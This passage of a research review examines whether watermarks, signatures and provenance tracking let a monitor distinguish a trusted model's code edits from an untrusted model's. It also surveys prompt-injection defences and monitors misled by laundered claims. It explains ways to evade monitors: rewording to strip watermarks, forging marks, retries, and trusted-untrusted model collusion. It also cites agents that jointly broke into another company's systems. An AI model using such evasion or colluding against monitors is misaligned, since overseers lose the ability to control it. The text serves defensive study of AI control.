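A missing mark is also weak evidence. Anthropic says the mark may not be found in short or heavily edited text, in output from models that did not yet support it, or in output from features that still don't. Text from six older models, including Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, may not reliably carry the mark if the customer changes the temperature, top_k or top_p from its default. Top_k restricts the choice of each token to the k most probable ones, and top_p restricts it to the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

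Anthropic gives no such warning for the 13 newer models on its list. The difference could cause problems for a control system, because the trusted model is usually the less capable one and may well be an older model such as Haiku 4.5. Operators might also lower its temperature to make its edits more predictable. A monitor that accepted only marked text could then reject much of the trusted model's work without any sign of why.

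OpenAI describes similar limits. In an interview in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026, China Science Daily), Xiang Li, the first author of the textGrain report, says the mark can serve as a lead when tracing a text but can't show how much of it came from an AI and how much from a person. It presumably can't show how much of a function each of two models wrote either.

Some of these problems would remain even with a better watermark. In a study funded by the European Commission, Puccetti finds that marks that survive editing can be forged, because someone can change what a text says and leave the mark in place. Marks that nobody can forge, such as signed metadata, are easy to remove. Using both doesn't fully solve the problem, since an altered text without its metadata can still carry the watermark. A monitor could require both, but the watermark would add very little to a valid signature.

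### OpenAI's error rates and the monitor

Neither of Anthropic's two explanations of its watermark gives an error rate. OpenAI has published some figures, which Rijo reports. With a target false-positive rate of 1%, its detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages and about 95% of 400-token passages. These passages were about psychology, where sentences can be phrased in many ways. OpenAI says detection rates were "substantially lower" for subjects with less choice of wording, such as mathematics.

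The editing tests used the longer, 400-token texts. According to 樊, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms reduced detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% reduced it to the much-quoted 17%. Detection would probably be even lower for a 200-token passage with a quarter of its words changed.

Suppose a monitor accepts only marked text and receives 1,000 passages from the trusted model. If OpenAI's rates applied, it would refuse this many:

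| Passages from the trusted model | Detection rate | Refused out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | 80% | 200 |
| 400 tokens, unedited | 95% | 50 |
| 400 tokens, 10% of words replaced | 66% | 340 |
| 400 tokens, 25% of words replaced | 17% | 830 |

Of 1,000 unmarked passages from elsewhere, about 10 would pass by chance, whatever their length. This is before anyone tries to forge the mark.

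The 10 wrong acceptances are the dangerous errors, and their share of the accepted text depends on how much each model writes. Suppose the untrusted model is more capable and so writes 9,000 of every 10,000 passages. A monitor that tests all 10,000 will accept about 800 passages from the trusted model and 90 from the untrusted one. About one in ten accepted passages would then come from the untrusted model, even though the false-positive rate is only 1%.

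Retries make this worse: at this rate, 69 independent attempts give the untrusted model an even chance of at least one acceptance.

The operator could set a stricter threshold, but the detector would then miss more of the trusted model's text. A rough estimate can be made by assuming that the scores of marked and unmarked passages follow normal distributions with the same spread. For 200-token passages, a detection rate of 80% at a 1% false-positive rate then puts the two averages about 3.2 standard deviations apart. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% would reduce detection to about 53%. At a false-positive rate of one in a million, the detector would find about 6% of 200-token passages and 22% of 400-token passages.

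A digital signature doesn't require this compromise. At the usual 128-bit level of security, a guessed signature has about one chance in 3 × 10³⁸ of passing. All 1,000 of the trusted model's passages would pass if nobody had changed them, and realistically none of the 1,000 from elsewhere would pass with a guessed signature. A watermark tolerates edits that would break a signature, but in OpenAI's results, fairly modest rewording removed much of that advantage.

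If the monitor instead flags text with the untrusted model's watermark, the table suggests it would miss 200 of 1,000 unedited 200-token passages. It would miss 830 of 1,000 longer passages after a quarter of the words had changed. This rule is therefore hard to recommend wherever another model or a person could reword the text before the monitor checks it.

OpenAI's figures may also be too optimistic for a company's own text. Li says settings tuned for English can't carry over to Chinese without adjustment, because the languages differ in vocabulary and the statistics of word choice. The same is probably true of code. OpenAI cautions that strong results under ideal conditions do "not guarantee reliable detection in everyday use".

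The watermark seems to have little effect on the model. 樊 reports that OpenAI's Astra model showed no practically meaningful loss on several benchmarks with the watermark switched on. OpenAI says that textGrain matched or beat the other schemes it tested, including SynthID-Text, but Rijo reports that the company gave no figures for the comparison. OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source, which would let outsiders run the kind of forgery tests that researchers have already run on the public version of SynthID-Text.

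### One key for every model?

These calculations assume that the untrusted model's text has no watermark or a different one. That assumption may be wrong if both models come from the same provider.

No provider appears to have said publicly that it uses a separate key for each model. Anthropic refers to "our key" in the singular and describes a positive result as a sign that Claude may have processed the text, without naming a particular model. Rijo reports that OpenAI's detector shows only whether it has found an OpenAI watermark. Either company might have several keys and not reveal which one matched, but a monitor would then be no better able to tell the models apart than if they all shared one key.

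Suppose the trusted model is Claude Haiku 5.5 and the untrusted one is Claude Fable 5.2, and both carry Anthropic's watermark. If Anthropic's detector worked as well as OpenAI's and treated the two models alike, about 800 of 1,000 untrusted 200-token passages would pass, instead of 10. The detector would be working correctly, but it would only confirm that the edit came from a Claude model, which the monitor already knew.

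Separate watermark keys for different models seem feasible. In May 2026 OpenAI began using Google's SynthID for its images. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that its public checker looks for SynthID marks from OpenAI. SynthID can therefore distinguish one company's images from another's, and there is no obvious reason it couldn't distinguish two models' text.

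A watermark with several keys still can't distinguish two models that share the same set of keys. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a text watermark that uses multiple secret keys, but their purpose is to keep repeated answers varied. Mistral reports detection rates of 91 to 95% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At those rates, a monitor would reject 50 to 90 of the trusted model's 1,000 passages and accept about one of the 1,000 from elsewhere.

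A commenter on Aaronson's post, Brian Slesinsky, asked how often Anthropic would replace its keys, since a detector could then estimate when Claude wrote a text. This would help identify an old edit that had been resubmitted, but it would not distinguish two models running on the same day unless each had its own key.

A company that rents its models could work around a shared key by choosing the trusted and untrusted models from different providers. Anthropic says that another company's watermark would use a different key, so Anthropic's detector should not respond to it. With OpenAI's API, the company might instead be able to turn the watermark on for only the trusted model, if OpenAI allows a separate choice for each model. Either arrangement could still fail if the untrusted model copied watermarked text from its prompt.

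### Who can use the detectors

A monitor also needs access to a detector, and all three companies restrict that access. Aaronson says that Google tightly limits who can check text for Gemini's mark, which frustrates academics who want to know whether students used AI. When Anthropic announced its watermark, Aaronson understood that anyone would be able to check for it, but as of December 2026, Anthropic's text detector is in private preview. Eligible users include regulators, law enforcement, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups in the EU.

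Anthropic also gives access to selected businesses that must check their own Claude output to comply with the AI Act. A company that wanted to supervise an untrusted coding model might qualify if it had this duty, but Anthropic doesn't list supervising a model as one of the purposes.

Researchers and expert organisations can apply to OpenAI for access to its text watermark detector, and OpenAI decides each case separately. Rijo reports that OpenAI kept the detector off the public web because it could miss watermarks and give false positives. OpenAI's checkers for images and audio are open to everyone, as is Anthropic's tool for reading the signed C2PA labels on files. None of these public tools would help with a code edit that arrives as plain text.

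The EU's code lets signatories limit the detector to verified experts, because watermarks in free-form text may be less reliable. Restricting access also makes the watermark harder to forge or remove, unless an attacker can get the same information from the monitor's decisions.

Puccetti suggests a central service that would first look for signed metadata and, if it found none, send the text to each participating provider's detector. A company would then not have to apply to every provider separately. But the service would identify the provider rather than the model, and the monitor would have to wait for several outside detectors before allowing an edit.

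A company that runs its own models can avoid the access problem by using the open-source SynthID-Text with a different secret key for each model. It can run the detector itself, choose its threshold and measure the error rates on its own code. But that company also controls the software that collects each model's output, so it could sign the edits there instead of watermarking them.

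## Tests in which the origin of text decides what an agent may do

A monitor that knows which source an edit came from still needs rules about what text from each source is allowed to affect. Researchers have mostly tested such rules against prompt injection, in which an AI agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email, web page or file. The attacker is an outsider, as in most agent security research, but the problem resembles the payment case because text from a low-trust source could steer a system that also has trusted sources.

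### Composable Trust

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, July 2026) proposes ranking every input by the channel it arrives on, regardless of any claims the input contains about itself. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents, and finally web pages and tool results.

A fixed program, not a model, then applies five rules:

1. The operation comes from the highest-ranked instruction present.
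2. Anything made from several inputs takes the lowest rank among them.
3. Only a separate authorisation, which text can't forge, can raise a rank.
4. An action runs only if the inputs that control it rank high enough.
5. Every stored result keeps its rank.

Suppose the operator asks for a summary of a bug report, and the report contains the words "approve the refund". The model might write "approved" in its summary, but no refund goes out, because the operator's instruction determines which operation the program runs.

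Shkolnikov proved that lower-ranked input can't change the operation or authorise an action, by checking 8,729 configurations of ranked inputs and extending the result to longer chains of inputs. The proof doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, so it would hold even if the supplier had trained the model to misbehave. But it assumes that nobody has compromised the program, the operator or the software that carries out actions, and that every input has the right channel label.

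The proof does not cover what the model writes. To protect that text, the model first rewrites each lower-ranked input as plain facts without commands. It then answers from the cleaned inputs, which the software has marked with their ranks. Shkolnikov measured how often this worked on an unmodified Gemma 4 26B, with material that had not been used to tune the prompts. Some of the attacks came from AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks and prompt injections.

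| Injected instruction | Resisted without the defence | Resisted with it |
|---|---|---|
| Write a particular word | 31% | 100% |
| Do a different task | 42% | 91% |
| AgentDojo templates | 3% | 89% |
| All of these | 27% | 94% |

A judge model counted an attack as successful only if the answer carried out the instruction. Searching for the demanded words instead shows a rise from 25% to 85%, partly because the search also counts answers that quote the words while refusing.

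The system's score on ordinary tasks fell from 77% to 73%, so it kept about 96% of its original performance. But there were only 30 of these tasks, and the whole difference comes from one of them, so the true drop could be zero or several times larger.

Shkolnikov also had a second model, Gemma 4 31B, adapt its attacks to the defence. The system resisted 87% of attempts for the kinds of attack that succeeded most often (30 scenarios per kind, 95% confidence interval 70 to 95%). None of 12 attempts to trigger an unauthorised action worked.

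The failures affected only the text. In one, the model was asked to summarise the relationship between two characters but wrote a haiku. That is harmless, but the text a coding agent writes is code. If the operator has ordered an edit to the payment module, the rules allow the edit, and the proof doesn't guarantee that lower-ranked text hasn't introduced a flaw into it.

### Authenticated prompts in A2AS

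*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a security framework for agents that includes authenticated prompts. The software computes a hash from information such as a prompt's origin, content and metadata, and checks the hash before the model processes the prompt. If the hash is valid, the system may record the metadata for later audits. If it isn't, the operator can have the system reject the prompt and log the full request for investigation.

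The authors compare this to signing API requests with a message authentication code. An ordinary hash, without a secret key, wouldn't be enough.

The check can detect changes made after the software computed the hash, but not a harmful instruction that was already there. In one of the paper's examples, an email with an injected command reaches the agent inside a tool result that has its own hash. The agent avoids the attack only because it has written safety instructions to ignore such commands.

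Neelou and colleagues report no measurements of authenticated prompts or of the A2AS framework as a whole, and they list benchmarking as future research. Their paper specifies A2AS but doesn't show that authenticating prompts reduces attacks.

### Checking values before an action

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tests FIDES, a system built at Microsoft in which an agent's permissions depend on where particular pieces of information came from. FIDES treats anything a model writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted too, and its policies can block consequential actions that depend on such text.

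This could quickly leave an agent unable to do anything, so FIDES stores untrusted text in named variables. The agent can use a tool to send "email 1" to a colleague without reading the email. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo. With the policy checks off, its other mechanisms reduced task performance by 6.3% compared with a basic agent.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) checks individual values, such as the payee of a bank transfer. Before the task starts, a model that reads the user's request but no untrusted text decides which sources may supply each sensitive value. When the agent proposes a transfer, a fixed program checks that the payee appears in an allowed source. An allowed source can be the request itself, an authenticated source that the request names, or the user's protected records.

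ROPE requires more than a valid signature. Ma and colleagues give the example of a signed advertisement. It certainly came from the advertiser, but the user never asked the agent to follow it. Similarly, the trusted model's signature on an edit doesn't by itself authorize a change to the payment module.

On AgentDyn, a harder set of agent tasks, attacks succeeded 0.2 to 0.3% of the time across four models with ROPE, compared with 49.6% for an undefended GPT-4o-mini. ROPE also reduced the share of ordinary tasks GPT-4o-mini completed from 46.7% to 36.7%. Attacks optimised against ROPE were hardly more successful. Ma and colleagues also prove that a guarded value can't come only from text an attacker could write, provided that the platform reports origins correctly, protects the user's records and lists every sensitive value.

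Such strict rules can also make legitimate tasks fail. ROPE blocked payment of a genuine electricity bill because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill, which an attacker could have changed. Of the 96 ordinary tasks that failed after ROPE blocked a step, 83 had this kind of problem.

Across all the basic tests, 51 attacks still succeeded. In 21 of them, the harm was in a message to a legitimate recipient, such as a phishing link sent to a colleague the user had named. ROPE doesn't restrict the origin of a message's wording, because the agent is supposed to write it. Similarly, ROPE could make sure a code edit went to the right repository, but not that the code was safe.

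*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks both where information came from and whether the user's request authorises the action's effects. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang and Li, 2026) describes a similar check. PACE had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied in 14, while task performance fell by at most three percentage points. The tested version of PACE can restore calls that its origin check has blocked, so the paper's strongest guarantee doesn't apply to it.

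Li and colleagues tested the parts separately and found that most of the security came from checking the effects against the user's request. A company with an untrusted coding model could therefore benefit more from limiting what an edit may do than from knowing who wrote it.

### True labels on unvetted content

A trusted model can produce an edit without checking it. Suppose the untrusted model writes a refund function with a reversed comparison, and the trusted model translates it into another programming language or corrects a typo. The trusted model wrote the resulting text, so a signature or recomputation check will pass, and a watermark check may pass too.

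Such copying is also hard to detect from the text alone. PACE checks for protected values that an agent has re-encoded in standard ways, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it misses paraphrases and translations.

The definition of semantic laundering in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) fits these cases. A weakly supported claim passes through a tool, an interface or a model and is then treated as strongly supported, although nobody has added evidence or a better argument. A monitor makes this mistake if it treats the trusted model's name on a translated edit as a sign that the trusted model reviewed the edit.

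Text can also mislead a model when there is no attacker. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) gave models sets of web pages that all repeated one unreliable source. When asked directly, GPT-4o judged the sources correctly in 97 of 100 cases. But when the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own verdict to the summary cut this to 3.

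Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, found the same problem in models acting as monitors. Each monitor had to decide whether to approve a risky action, given a note claiming that someone had authorised it. Removing the note's statement that the claim was unverified raised approval from 5% to 60% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B.

Hu then put an ordinary summariser and a memory program between the original note and the monitor. Three monitors approved 57 to 81% of risky actions, compared with 0 to 5% when they saw the original warning. A better summariser kept the warning's wording 98% of the time, but the two monitors in that test still approved 43 to 48% of risky actions, perhaps because the warning often came at the end, away from the claim.

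Naming the source of a claim worked less well than saying that nobody had checked it. Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of the risky actions when the label was "requester-reported", compared with 16% in the same test when it was "unverified". If the monitor is a language model, an accurate note that the trusted model wrote an edit could have a similar weakness. The monitor might need to be told explicitly that nobody had reviewed the code.

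The trusted model might also deliberately collude with the untrusted one. If it approved or rewrote a harmful edit as part of that collusion, every check of the edit's origin would still pass. Fixing the seed limits hidden messages, but it doesn't show whether the model's judgement was honest. Operators need evidence other than provenance that the trusted model is unlikely to collude.

Agents have already acted together in ways their operators did not intend. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents communicated through shared channels and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident is not evidence that a trusted model would vouch for an untrusted one's work, and none of the experiments on origin-based permissions described here tested whether one would.

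### Tracking what the model read

The main published reply is to track a model's inputs as well as its outputs. Composable Trust and FIDES both give an output the lowest trust level of anything that went into it. Under this rule, the trusted model's translation of an untrusted edit counts as untrusted and gets a full review.

*PerMIT* (2026) applies a similar rule to an agent's long-term memory. Summaries of untrusted text stay untrusted, and repeating a claim doesn't count as independent support. The system has to record the source when it stores or summarises a text because, as *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out, a later check of the wording can't recover a discarded source.

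Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, simulated an attacker who floods an agent's memory with false facts. The attack never succeeded when the agent limited its trust in each source. It succeeded every time when the same facts arrived through a trusted tool, but failed again when the agent gave them the trust level of their original source. Singh did not build a system to track original sources, which is the hard part, so the simulation shows only how much such tracking would help.

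The same limit also blocks useful information. When a low-trust source supplied genuine corrections, the memory's accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. This could be a serious drawback in a two-model system, because a more capable untrusted model may often be right about a bug.

Labels also spread between agents. In simulations by Gregory and colleagues, any agent that handled sensitive information passed the sensitive label on with its later work, and there was no way to remove it. Dividing a task among more agents slowed the spread, but even the best arrangement could not prevent it. More agents also meant more connections to monitor. Five fully connected agents have 10 connections, while twenty have 190. The simulations used no language models, so the size of the effect in real systems is uncertain.

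Tracking can also be slow. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports substantial delays from methods that run a model several times or replace text with variables.

If the trusted model reviews or corrects the untrusted model's edits, nearly everything it writes will inherit the lower trust level. The monitor would have to review almost all of it in full, so knowing that the trusted model wrote it would save little work. Costa and colleagues mention a less strict method that works out which inputs influenced an answer, then regenerates it from those inputs alone. This could help when the trusted model has seen an untrusted edit but not used it.

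FIDES also allows exceptions for very short answers. An isolated model can read untrusted text and return only yes or no, and the operator's policy may accept that answer because one bit gives an attacker little influence. This exception is risky for a monitor because it approves or rejects an edit with a single yes or no, so one wrong answer is enough to let a harmful edit through.

Tracking works only for the information flows that the system records, and Li and colleagues limit their guarantees to those flows. If two models cooperated without leaving a record, the trusted model's output would keep its high rank. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) notes that a trust label describes only the channel a text arrived on, so even a complete record does not show that the content is good.

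Hu suggests attaching the result of any check to the claim in a separate field that the monitor reads directly. For the payment edit, the field could state who wrote the edit, what the writer had read and whether anyone had reviewed the code. Hu did not build this, but Jiao and colleagues tested something close to it. When a structured field contained the correct verdict on a claim's sources, four models presented none of 400 weak claims as established and accepted all 384 well-supported ones.

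The verdicts in that test were always correct. If a mistaken or cooperating model filled in the field, the monitor would receive a wrong verdict. Signing the field wouldn't prevent this. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) makes the same point about evidence from compromised systems.
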